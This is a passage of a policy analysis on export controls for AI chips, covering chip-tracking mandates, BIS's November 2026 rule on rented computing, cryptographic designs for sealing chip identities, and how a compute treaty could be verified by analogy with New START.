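The Semiconductor Industry Association's case rests largely on trust. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), president John Neuffer warned that rushing into unproven security features risked "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". ITI's Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would market their chips as "tracking-free". He notes that some countries are replacing US software with open-source programs and others have banned some US software from government use. These are real signs of distrust, but they concern software, and Flynn himself calls the allies' concerns unfounded.

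The association also called the mechanisms "potentially infeasible", but that claim has become harder to believe. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, recalls Nvidia's representatives answering the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". This is one politician's memory of private talks, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. But 18 days after the report, Nvidia announced its own requirement.

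The NBC News story *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that companies that sell tracking technology endorsed the act in a June 2026 letter. One signatory, GeoComply, called better location checks a straightforward win for American security and industry. GeoComply sells location checks, so its support is better evidence of whether the technology works than of whether foreign buyers would accept it.

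There is little evidence about actual purchases, and most of it comes from China. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips in 2025. But in January 2026, it let three of its largest technology companies buy H200s, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Washington Examiner. At the time, Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act, and Nvidia had announced its monitoring service only a month earlier. This timing suggests that fear of tracking was not the main obstacle. Reuters attributed the change to Beijing's attempt to balance its need for AI chips against support for its own chip makers.

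Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centers were near zero by August, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Either US license conditions or China's industrial policy could explain that, even without tracking.

There appears to be no public case outside China of a buyer turning down American chips because of tracking. Industry executives, who oppose the rules, predict a "chilling effect" on export deals, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers in Malaysia, was more cautious, telling Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" and that their effect on business was yet to be determined. He also worried about "vilifying an entire region", since customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of checks.

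Alphabet reportedly tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centers to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Tracking by a foreign government is different from tracking by the chips' owner, but the example suggests that buyers may care more about who receives the data than about whether the chip can be identified.

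Supporters think tracking would increase sales, because BIS could approve exports that it would otherwise block for fear of smuggling. This is plausible, and it is consistent with Rudometkin's willingness to install the software in return for approvals. Orders over the next year will be hard to interpret, because BIS's new license requirement for Malaysia and its neighbors took effect only 11 days before Nvidia announced its own requirement. Either could explain a fall in Southeast Asian sales.

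### What a total would still give away

If the Malaysian operator sent BIS only a proven total, BIS would not see the operator's sites, repairs or resale partners. BIS also couldn't match customers to machines, because it would have no chip identities to link to other records. A leak from BIS would expose only one number per operator.

The number of chips an operator has can itself be sensitive. BIS already knows roughly how many the operator bought, but competitors and host governments may not. If BIS published a total of 11,000 H100s for a country with two operators, the one with 10,000 could work out that its rival had 1,000. More operators would make this harder, but others could sometimes still infer a newcomer's count. If a national total went from 40,000 to 40,512 in the month that a startup opened its first data center, the startup probably has 512 chips.

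An operator could avoid giving a number by proving only that at least 99% of its chips had replied. This would work well for an operator with 10,000 chips, which could have up to 100 under repair and still pass. A company with 64 chips in eight servers would fail whenever one server broke, because each server holds 12.5% of its chips. If it passed, BIS would know that all 64 were running.

BIS could pool 50 such companies and ask for a single total. That would hide each company's size, but if eight chips failed to report, BIS wouldn't know which company to ask about them.

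## Can chip identity be sealed until there is cause to look?

Chip identities can stay sealed in normal times, but sealing works better for a chip that turns up in the wrong place than for one that disappears. If a chip replies from near Hong Kong, a regulator can open that one reply and learn whose chip it was. If a chip never replies, there is nothing to open, and someone has to identify it by comparing the whole sale list with every chip that did reply.

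Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study proposed security processors that would let AI chips prove how their owners had used them. They argue that inspectors can't pick chips to check for tampering unless someone knows which chips each owner has. They think a system could do without a registry of who has which chip only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and always blocked forbidden uses, and if chips without the devices posed no risk. They don't expect these conditions to hold when governments first rely on the technology. But Nvidia or the operator could keep the registry instead of a government, or each chip could include its identity in its replies in encrypted form.

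### Nvidia keeps the list and reports exceptions

For the Malaysian operator's 10,000 H100s, this design might work as follows:

1. Nvidia and the server makers record which chips went to the operator and under which license.
2. The chips send signed, timed replies to Nvidia every month.
3. Nvidia compares the replies with the list.
4. If a chip replies from the wrong country or doesn't reply at all, Nvidia asks the operator to explain.
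5. If the explanation is poor, Nvidia sends BIS the chip's serial number, its buyer and the date of its last reply.

BIS learns nothing about chips that don't trigger a report, and whether a silent chip triggers one depends on the law's wording. The original Senate version of the Chip Security Act required license holders to report "credible information" that a product was in the wrong place or had gone to the wrong user. Silence arguably shows neither. Huizenga's June text would let Commerce make a failed check the trigger, which covers silence. That makes sense because, as Burga explains in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, taking a chip offline doesn't prove that it was smuggled, but it does end the proof that it wasn't, so BIS knows where to look.

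BIS would have to trust Nvidia to search for missing chips and report them, even when the customer is large. The Megaspeed affair is not encouraging, because the inquiry began with Commerce officials, not a report from Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said its general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed after some inspections of shipments were blocked. He conceded that chips had reached China, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". If that is right, Nvidia's sale list often ends too early to show who lost a chip.

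The most likely abuse is that Nvidia notices 600 silent chips at a valued customer and accepts a weak excuse. BIS would probably not notice, because it also receives no reports when a fleet is in order. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Some of those chips have reportedly appeared in Shanghai. Warren is a critic, and Huang maintains that Nvidia has obeyed the export laws. But the dispute shows how little outsiders can do to check a count that only the seller has made.

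BIS could test Nvidia by asking a cooperative operator to switch off 20 chips and seeing whether Nvidia reports it. It could also have Nvidia publish a commitment to its list every quarter, so that Nvidia couldn't rewrite the list after a scandal. But neither measure would protect operators if Nvidia secretly gave BIS the entire list, and they would have no way to notice.

### The operator commits to an inventory

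The operator could instead keep the list and give BIS only a short string that fixes its contents, as Nvidia could do with the sale list:

1. At the start of the quarter, the operator writes an entry for each chip with its serial number, public key, site and status, such as "running" or "under repair".
2. It adds a long random number to each entry and hashes the result. Without the random numbers, anyone with the sale list could guess entries, hash them and look for matches.
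3. It combines the hashes into one string and publishes it.
4. Later, BIS demands entry 4,817. The operator hands over the entry, its random number and the 14 hashes that connect it to the string.
5. BIS recalculates the string. If it matches, the operator must have written the entry before it knew which one BIS would pick. An inspector can then go and find the chip.

Publishing the string stops the operator from showing one inventory to BIS and another to the Malaysian authorities, or from altering the inventory afterwards. The inventory can still be false, since the operator can list 600 chips that are already in Shenzhen.

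A false entry looks like any other until somebody checks it, so BIS can't wait for suspicion before making its first demands. A workable rule might let BIS open 60 random entries a quarter without giving a reason, and require a court order or documented grounds for more. Checking those 60 entries would expose a 600-chip loss about 98% of the time, if BIS insisted on seeing the chip listed in each one, and would reveal 0.6% of the inventory.

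BIS could abuse this design by demanding thousands of entries to map the company's business. The operator would notice immediately, because only the operator can open an entry. This design protects operators from secret searches better than any other.

However, the operator can refuse to open entries, or claim to have lost the random numbers. A US court order has little force in Kuala Lumpur, so the export license would have to require the operator to open entries. BIS could then treat an entry that the operator can't open as a missing chip, and stop further shipments if there were many such entries. An auditor could hold a spare copy of the list, but BIS might then persuade the auditor to open it in secret.

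### Chips sign as a group

The cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. Each member of a group signs with its own secret, one public key is enough to check all the signatures, and outsiders can't tell which member signed. An opening authority can, which is the feature that direct anonymous attestation lacks. With AI chips, the process might be:

1. Nvidia enrolls each chip and gives it a credential tied to its entry on the sale list.
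2. The chip signs its quarterly reply and attaches its identity, encrypted so that only the opening key can read it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the encrypted identity is the chip's own.
3. A landmark server checks the signature and stores it.
4. Five bodies each hold a share of the opening key. They might be BIS, a Malaysian ministry, a US court, an auditor and an industry association. Any three can open a signature together.
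5. When BIS wants a signature opened, it records the reason in a log that all five can read. Three of them then combine their shares, and the result names the chip.

The key is split because a single authority would have too much power. Ling, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Accountable Tracing Signatures from Lattices*, point out that the authority in an ordinary scheme can unmask anyone at will and that nobody can verify whether it deserves trust. *PLATRS* (2026), which describes a signature scheme for blockchains with restricted membership, suggests splitting the key and requiring a recorded dispute before any opening. It notes that giving one authority the key determines who can open a signature but not when. Splitting the key doesn't determine when either, because three shares open a signature whether or not a court has approved. The court requirement therefore depends on the holders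 refusing to use their shares without approval.

Under this design, three holders could collude to unseal an operator's chip identities without cause, or block a justified request from BIS by refusing it. Malaysia might well insist on a veto, which would let it block any investigation of a company it favors.

Three colluding holders could open a copy of a signature without touching the log or the chip. The operator would not notice, and perhaps only a whistleblower would reveal it. The holders might also try to blame the wrong chip, but cryptography protects better against that. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) sets a formal test in which a dishonest opener must be unable to prove that a signature came from the wrong member. The paper assumes an honest issuer, which here would be Nvidia, so Nvidia should not also hold a share. *Isogeny-based Group Signatures and Accountable Ring Signatures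 in QROM* (2021) adds a proof that anyone can use to check an opening, although it doesn't yet cover the exact result.

Some schemes limit which signatures an authority can open. Ling and colleagues describe one in which a separate official, the admitter, must first approve the signed message. Approving a message exposes everyone who signed it. If all 10,000 chips sign "2027-Q1, Malaysia", approving that message would expose all of them, so the wording would have to differ by license or delivery.

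Another kind of scheme has a trapdoor for each member, a piece of data that identifies that member's signatures and no one else's. If agents seized a chip in Hong Kong, they could use its trapdoor to find its old replies. The authority that issues the trapdoors could still identify every member.

Markulf Kohlweiss and Ian Miers tried to fix this in 2015. In their scheme, the authority decides as each member joins whether it will be able to trace that member. Members can't tell what it chose, but the authority must disclose its choices later. It could make 500 chips from a suspicious distributor traceable and leave the rest permanently anonymous. But investigators usually become suspicious of a chip long after it has joined. Ling and colleagues built a version meant to resist quantum computers and called it "still far from being practical".

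### When a chip goes silent

Suppose again that 600 of the operator's 10,000 chips are in Shenzhen and the other 9,400 reply. The 600 have signed nothing this quarter, so there are no signatures to open. BIS can identify them only by taking the sale list and crossing off every chip that replied:

10,000 sold − 9,400 identified replies = 600 missing chips

With group signatures, the holders would have to open all 9,400 replies. To identify the 6% of chips that weren't where they should be, BIS would learn the identity of every chip that was. There are ways to avoid this, but each needs smaller groups or a party that BIS can trust or check.

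| Who does the comparison | Missing chips BIS can name | Other chips BIS can name |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, after all replies are opened | 600 | 9,400 |
| BIS, after opening replies from two short deliveries | 600 | 400 |
| Nvidia, an auditor or a secure enclave | 600 | None |
| The operator, with 60 random checks by BIS | 600, if the operator is honest | 60 |

The second row assumes that the 600 missing chips came from two deliveries of 500 chips each, and that each reply proves which delivery its chip belongs to. BIS would see that those two deliveries were short and ask the holders to open only the 400 replies from them. If a smuggler had instead taken 30 chips from each of 20 deliveries, the holders would have to open every reply.

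Nvidia could make the comparison most easily. If the quarterly codes come from the chips' public keys, Nvidia can calculate them itself. Given the codes that arrived, it could list the chips that had not replied without unsealing anything, but it would also learn which chips had replied.

The operator already knows which chips it has. It could mislead BIS by reporting that 600 chips still in its racks are missing, so that investigators would look for the wrong ones. The chips in Shenzhen would then be among the 9,400 entries it claimed were present. BIS's random checks of those entries would probably expose the lie.

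Trapdoors would be more useful once BIS knows the identities of the 600 chips. The authority could issue trapdoors for those chips alone and recover their earlier replies, which would show when each chip last reported. BIS would not need to open the replies of the other 9,400.

Group signatures are most useful when a chip signs something suspicious. If two operators claim the same chip, or a reply comes from the wrong country, the holders can open only one or two signatures. *PLATRS* describes another case, in which a member with modified software avoids looking like a duplicate by sending a different code each time. Opening the signatures shows that they came from the same member.

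BIS may also need to know what a chip did while it was silent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips log when they are on and off, and that owners explain the gaps when inspectors visit. If a chip returned after three months with a log showing that it had run throughout, a broken power supply would not plausibly explain its silence, but a chip that never returned would provide no log.

Missing replies therefore have to count as cause to look, and the operator should know in advance how many will trigger a look. The 1% monthly threshold for counts could also trigger the opening of sealed replies. An operator with 10,000 chips could then sell 100 without exceeding the threshold, which is another reason to allow some random checks without cause.

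### Gun sales and bank reports

US law already leaves some identifying records with private firms. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, licensed gun dealers record who buys each weapon. When police recover a gun, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asks the manufacturer which wholesaler received that serial number, then asks the wholesaler which dealer received it, and then asks the dealer who bought it. The dealer has 24 hours to answer. A 1986 law bars ATF from making dealers send their records to a central government registry.

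The same method would work for an H100 that agents found in Hong Kong, if every company in the chain had kept its records. It works poorly for a gun that nobody has found. Dealers must report stolen or lost guns within 48 hours, and ATF inspectors compare a dealer's records with the guns in the shop. BIS would need to make the same comparison for chips. After the retail sale, many states don't require any record of a gun's later owners. An export license, by contrast, can require a buyer to keep accounting for its chips, and the chips can help by replying to queries.

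Legal limits on gun records haven't always held. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that ATF had broken a spending law by gathering records from closed gun dealers on a single server. ATF deleted the records. The gun owners could hardly have discovered this themselves, and operators would be just as unlikely to find out if three holders of an opening key ignored the log.

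Bank reporting is closer to the design in which Nvidia reports exceptions. US banks keep their customers' transaction records and must report suspicious activity to the Treasury, usually within 30 days. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal 2023. Banks have reason to over-report, since they face penalties for missing a crime but rarely for filing a needless report. Nvidia might also over-report if BIS could fine it for missed diversions. If 0.2% of the 275,000 accelerators in Epoch AI's estimate for Malaysia sent no signal in a given month, Nvidia could report 550 chips to BIS, more than a third as many as the end-use checks BIS makes in a year.

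Nvidia could shorten the list by asking operators for explanations first, but that would warn the guilty ones. Banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a report about them. A similar rule for chips would help investigators, but an honest operator would never learn that Nvidia had reported it or get a chance to correct a mistake.

Private record-keepers can also save money by not looking for violations. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges over its anti-money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Prosecutors said it had left most of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years while limiting compliance spending. A rule that relied on Nvidia's reports would need examiners who could check how Nvidia searched for missing chips, including in months when it reported none.

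## Do limits on end users and rented computing need chip identity?

Limits on who may use or rent AI chips mostly don't need chip identity, because a breach depends on the customer, not the chip. A Chinese company can rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia while every chip stays in its rack and replies on time. To catch that, BIS needs to know how much computing power each customer gets and who controls the customer. Chip identity helps in a few narrower situations, such as when two companies report renting out the same chips.

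### What the November rule requires

According to BIS (2026), the interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from renting computing in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

The rule requires a license for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. BIS decides case by case, considering how well the country's own export controls work and how far it cooperates. Exporters that use the exception for US-headquartered buyers must report each month's sales by the first business day of the next month. According to the National Law Review, the report covers the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

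That list does not include serial numbers, so the reports identify every company but not the individual chips. BIS could add up the reports to find that a US cloud company had received 4,000 H100s in Malaysia, and compare that total with a later count. If one of those chips turned up in Shenzhen, BIS would have to ask Nvidia or the server maker who had bought it.

The exception is based on the assumption that a US headquarters makes diversion less likely. That is probably true on average, but Hao Global and Janford Realtor, the front companies in two of the smuggling cases, were in Texas and Florida. The license requirement would have affected Lui's alleged scheme more, because his supposed customers were in Malaysia and Singapore.

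The other part covers rented computing. A supplier needs a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that the chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A restricted company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

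An operator can also breach this part without moving any chips. If it starts renting to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, which needs a license. It is unclear which chips count as transferred, and a list of serial numbers would not settle this. If a customer grows from 700 H100s to 800, the transfer might involve the extra 100 or all 800. At $35,000 per chip, the maximum civil penalty would be about $7 million for 100 chips and $56 million for 800, if BIS valued the transaction at the price of the chips.

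Operators that already had such customers must have a license by 17 February 2027, not just a pending application, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The deadline applies to a "significant volume" of computing, a term the rule doesn't define. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that anything over 12 million TPP would probably qualify.

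The legal basis for limits on rented computing is shakier than for limits on shipments. BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also lobbied for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A court might agree that BIS needed them.

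### Twelve million TPP in chips

An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold works out to:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

That is about 94 eight-chip servers, or 7.5% of the Malaysian operator's fleet. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives the same figure for the H100 and the H200.

Nvidia's specification for the B200, a Blackwell chip, lists 9,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero, a speedup that TPP excludes. Without it, the speed is 4,500 trillion, so the TPP is 4,500 × 8, or 36,000. At that TPP, the threshold is about 333 chips, or 42 servers.

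The threshold is an aggregate. BIS defines aggregate TPP as the sum of the TPP of the chips in a group, so it doesn't depend on which individual chips they are. A customer with 400 H100s and 150 B200s has 11.8 million TPP and is under the limit, and would still be under it if the operator swapped every chip for another of the same model. BIS was already using the measure for licensing. In a copy of its regulations on CustomsMobile from August 2026, it told applicants to state the aggregate TPP of each item they wanted to export.

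The model of each chip does matter. If an operator reported that a customer was using 700 H100s, BIS would calculate 11.2 million TPP, but if the chips were really B200s, the total would be 25.2 million. A property proof from each chip, showing its model, would prevent this undercount without identifying individual chips.

The threshold also appears to depend on capacity rather than hours. Under this rule, an operator needs no license to rent a Chinese company 700 H100s for a year, which is about 6.1 million chip-hours, but needs one to rent it 800 for a week, which is about 134,000. That is an odd way to limit training, but it's easier to check, since the operator only has to show how many chips a customer could use and not how long it used them.

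An older control still applies below the threshold. BIS says that since 2023 its rules have covered chips exported "for" a restricted company, including chips for a data center where such a company rents more than 50% of the computing. In a data center with 400 H100s, a Chinese customer renting 250 would exceed 50% with only 4 million TPP. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies that read the control more narrowly to disclose their violations. The National Law Review mocked the idea that BIS had had this ban all along. To apply the 50% test, BIS needs to know the customer's total computing and the data center's.

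### Finding out who the customer is

Say the Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s, or 16 million TPP, to a company registered in Singapore whose parent is in Hangzhou. The operator could offer several kinds of evidence about the rental.

| Evidence | What BIS learns | What BIS still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and location of all 10,000 chips | All of them are in Malaysia | That the customer exists |
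| Total TPP for each customer | One customer has 16 million TPP | That its parent is in Hangzhou |
| Ownership records | The parent is in Hangzhou | How much computing the company rents |
| The customer's own contracts | Whom it says it trains models for | Any work outside the contracts |

BIS needs the second and third together. Neither requires a chip to identify itself.

The total for each customer has to come from the operator, because a chip doesn't know who is paying for it. BIS can still check whether the operator's figures add up:

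total capacity = rented to customers + operator's own use + idle or under repair

If the operator has proved a total of 160 million TPP, it can't leave out the Singapore company's 16 million without listing them somewhere else, perhaps under "idle". A thousand busy H100s can draw up to 700 kilowatts, and idle ones use far less, so electricity bills could reveal the false entry. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their power use and GPU imports, according to The Vanguard USA. The operator could instead credit the 16 million to a German customer that doesn't exist, which would match the electricity bills but not the bank records.

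An auditor could also pick a server at random, ask whose work was running on it and compare the answer with the billing records. The auditor needs only a rack number to identify the server, and BIS never needs to see that number.

Ownership is harder. Suppliers must now obtain information about a data center's customer checks, including whether any restricted person directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the problem before the sale. An operator could perhaps avoid naming its customers by stating that none of them has a restricted owner. The supplier could do little to check this, so it might prefer an auditor who sees the names and reports only the conclusion.

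Even a careful auditor can get ownership wrong. A company register may list a Singapore businessman as the owner of all the shares without recording that he holds them for someone in Hangzhou. Investigators faced a similar question about who really owned Megaspeed. A cryptographic proof that no customer in the operator's files has a Chinese parent would be only as reliable as those files.

The rule also covers the customer's customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it applies when a company from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. The operator in Johor may not know that its Japanese customer is building a model for a Chinese carmaker. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends contracts that ban such uses and give the operator the right to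 audit. It's unclear how much of the customer's computing counts toward the threshold if only a small part of its work is for the carmaker.

One exclusion depends on how the chips are used. No license is required for computing that a customer uses exclusively for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products or videos, if the supplier files certain information with BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. A video company with 2,000 H100s could recommend clips during the day and train a chatbot at night, on the same chips with the same total TPP. Neither chip identity nor total TPP would distinguish these uses, so BIS would need evidence about the workload. Katten adds that, based on the rule's introduction, operators relying on this exclusion will apparently need a license after 90 days anyway.

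### Linked sites and split customers

A customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting at several sites. The rule therefore adds up the computing at "linked data centers", meaning sites on a physical or digital network that lets them work together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. If the Malaysian operator rents a Chinese company 450 H100s in Johor and 450 in Selangor, each site provides 7.2 million TPP. The operator needs a license if the sites are linked, because the total is then 14.4 million.

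A list of the chips at each site doesn't show whether two sites are linked, because that depends on their cables and software. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate computing for restricted customers from everyone else's, which would make the totals easier to audit. Some operators may also disconnect sites from each other to stay under the threshold. This appears to be lawful, and it would at least make the computing less useful for a large training run.

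According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule is also unclear on whether an operator must add up the computing power of all its restricted customers. Five unrelated Chinese companies with 250 H100s each would have 4 million TPP apiece and 20 million together. Katten suggests tracking each customer group, which would catch one parent that rents through five subsidiaries but not five separate firms that share a data center.

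A bigger gap is that a customer can split its use across operators. A Chinese company could rent 500 H100s from each of three unconnected operators in Malaysia. Each operator could truthfully prove that it provides 8 million TPP, while the customer would have 24 million. The threshold applies to one data center or a linked group, so apparently none of the three would need a license. The customer might find it hard to train one large model across the three sites, but it could easily train several smaller ones or run finished models for its users. If it joined the sites with its own software, they might count as linked, but the operators might never find out.

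Someone has to add the three rentals together to notice any of this. No common register for doing so appears to exist, but each operator could report every large customer's ultimate parent and TPP to one. BIS would not have to see customers' names. An auditor could turn each parent's company number into a code for the quarter, as with the codes for chips, and BIS could ask for the name only when the total for one code passed 12 million TPP. The auditor would need a secret key, because company numbers are public and anyone could otherwise work out the code for every company in Hangzhou. If the operators failed to trace three subsidiaries to the same parent, the register would show three small customers.

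Chip identity would help the register avoid counting the same chips twice. Suppose Operator A rents 500 H100s to a reseller, which rents them to the Chinese company. If both report the rental, the register shows 16 million TPP and raises a false alarm, although the customer has only 8 million. Including a scoped pseudonym for each chip in the reports would show that the two sets of 500 are the same. The register could instead accept reports only from whoever runs the hardware, but Operator A would then have to know its reseller's customers.

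### A cap, a banned company and a fixed site

Other export rules limit how many chips someone can have, who can have them, or where they can be kept. Enforcing each of these limits requires different evidence than enforcing the others or the rental threshold.

| Rule | Is a total enough? | Is a property proof enough? | Is a named chip needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a set number of chips | Yes, if it leaves none out | No, it can't count | Rarely; a pseudonym can settle most disputes |
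| No chips for a named company | Only if broken down by company | It can show that a chip is there, but not since when | Yes, to show when and how the chip arrived |
| Chips must stay at one site | Yes, if it counts only chips from that license | No, because other chips can take their place | Mainly for repairs and replacements |

The January 2026 cap, which holds shipments to China and Macau to 50% of the US volume, is the simplest kind of limit, since the seller's shipping records give both totals. Smuggling distorts these totals slightly. If Nvidia sold 100,000 of a chip for use in the United States, it could ship 50,000 to China. But if smugglers had sent 10,000 of those US chips to China, the true US total would be 90,000 and the cap 45,000. BIS would need to know how many chips had been smuggled out, but not which ones.

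A cap on the chips a company holds is harder to check. An earlier BIS program for approved data center companies let a company place at most 25% of its AI computing power, measured in aggregate TPP, in certain countries. An operator has an incentive to leave chips out of the count to appear under such a cap, so a proof based on replies is weak evidence of compliance. If an inspector finds a room of running H100s, each chip can recalculate its code for the quarter, and the inspector can check whether that code was in the count without reading a serial number.

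Enforcing a ban on a named company starts with the seller's customer list and mostly involves checking company names. Chip identity matters once someone finds a chip at a banned company. Suppose an inspector finds an H100 at a company that BIS blacklisted in November 2026. A property proof would show that the chip is a genuine H100, which the company may have bought lawfully in 2024. Its serial number and the sale list could show that a distributor sold it to someone else in 2027.

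Blacklisted companies can also start new ones. BIS tried to address this in the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which extended the bans to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended the change that November. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*, a digest with machine-written summaries, lists a later notice that extended the suspension. Chip identities could reveal links that ownership records can't. If a new company's data center contains 400 chips that the sale list ties to a blacklisted company, investigators have good reason to ask how they got there. If the chips' codes changed every quarter, investigators wouldn't see that connection.

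The United Arab Emirates has the opposite arrangement, in which only transactions between companies the US government has already approved are exempt from a license. BIS still has to check who the companies are, but it has fewer to check.

Conditions that tie chips to one site have existed for years. The law firm King & Spalding described two versions of BIS's validated end-user program in 2024, one for specific locations in China and India and a new one for specific data centers. The November rule abolished the data center version and its reporting duties, but BIS can still make a specific site a condition of a license.

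Total chip counts at each site can miss swaps between an operator's sites. Suppose 5,000 H100s are licensed for Johor and 5,000 for Selangor, and the Selangor license bans foreign customers. If the operator swaps 500 chips in each direction, both sites still have 5,000. A count of only the chips in Johor that were sold under the Johor license would fall to 4,500, revealing the swap without identifying individual chips. An auditor would probably have to collect the chips' replies inside each building, since timing over the internet is too imprecise to tell the sites apart.

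When a repair replaces a chip, someone has to update the Johor list with the identity of both the old chip and the new one. Otherwise the count will fall by a few chips every month even when nothing is wrong.

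## What evidence would a treaty limiting AI computing need?

A treaty limiting AI computing could rely mostly on totals, but inspectors would still need a way to tell one chip from another. In nuclear arms control, the United States and Russia agreed to limit totals, and a code on every missile let inspectors check the declared figures. Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Evidence from declared chips can't reveal them, whether or not it identifies each chip, so a treaty would also need records from chip factories and considerable intelligence gathering.

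No government appears to be negotiating such a treaty. The closest effort is a new US-Chinese dialogue on what the Trump administration calls superintelligence. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover ways of testing models before release and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The article mentions no limit on chips.

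### When the suspect is a state

Suppose the United States and China each agreed to hold no more than 160 billion TPP of AI chips, the equivalent of 10 million H100s. If China exceeded the limit, the US government couldn't subpoena the owner, search the building or charge anyone, because China would control the site, the electricity records and the police. The US could protest, build more chips of its own or leave the treaty.

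Something similar happened with New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In 2022, Russia refused to let inspections resume after a pandemic pause, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation. The United States declared Russia in breach and then stopped sending it data on US missiles.

A government deciding how to respond doesn't need proof that would satisfy a jury. In the 1980s, US officials called verification effective if it would reveal a militarily significant breach in time to respond. For chips, what counts as significant depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the US order of 2023, since revoked, required reports. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days, that comes to about 3.1 × 10^21 operations per chip,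 so the run would need:

10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 H100s

The 600 chips missing from the Malaysian operator would need about 13 years to do the same work. BIS would want to find them and punish someone, but a treaty partner could probably ignore them.

A treaty ceiling would also give a state a reason to leave chips out of its count, as a cap might give a company, whereas an operator cheating on an export license hides that chips are missing.

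Both sides would also worry that inspectors were spies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. In the 1990s, the US pharmaceutical industry also lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. The paper suggests that data center inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring.

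Unlike a smuggler, an honest state has a reason to cooperate. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a party that suspects its rivals of breaking the rules may race ahead to avoid falling behind. If each side can prove its compliance, the other has less reason to race.

### New START's numbered missiles and unnumbered warheads

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and it allowed on-site inspections, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports. Every six months, the two governments exchanged a database that listed each missile and bomber with its base and a unique identifier that its owner had put on it. They also notified each other when a missile moved.

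Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The inspectors arrived at short notice, received a list of what was at the base and read the codes on the missiles. A missile whose code was missing from the list was evidence of a breach. Without the codes, a state could have passed off an extra missile as a declared one moved from another base.

New START also limited warheads but gave them no codes. The host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The host's crew then opened the missile's nose with the warheads under covers, and the inspectors counted the objects. The treaty therefore identified each missile but only counted the objects inside. Each government saw the other's codes, while the public saw only totals.

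An AI treaty could copy this by listing servers and counting the chips in a few of them. But each side had at most a few hundred deployed missiles and bombers, whereas 10 million chips would fill 1.25 million servers, some of them at military sites. Giving a rival the full list would reveal far more than a list of missile silos, most of which satellites can see anyway. A state could instead share a short string that commits it to the list, as an operator could under a sealed system, and then reveal only the entries that inspectors pick.

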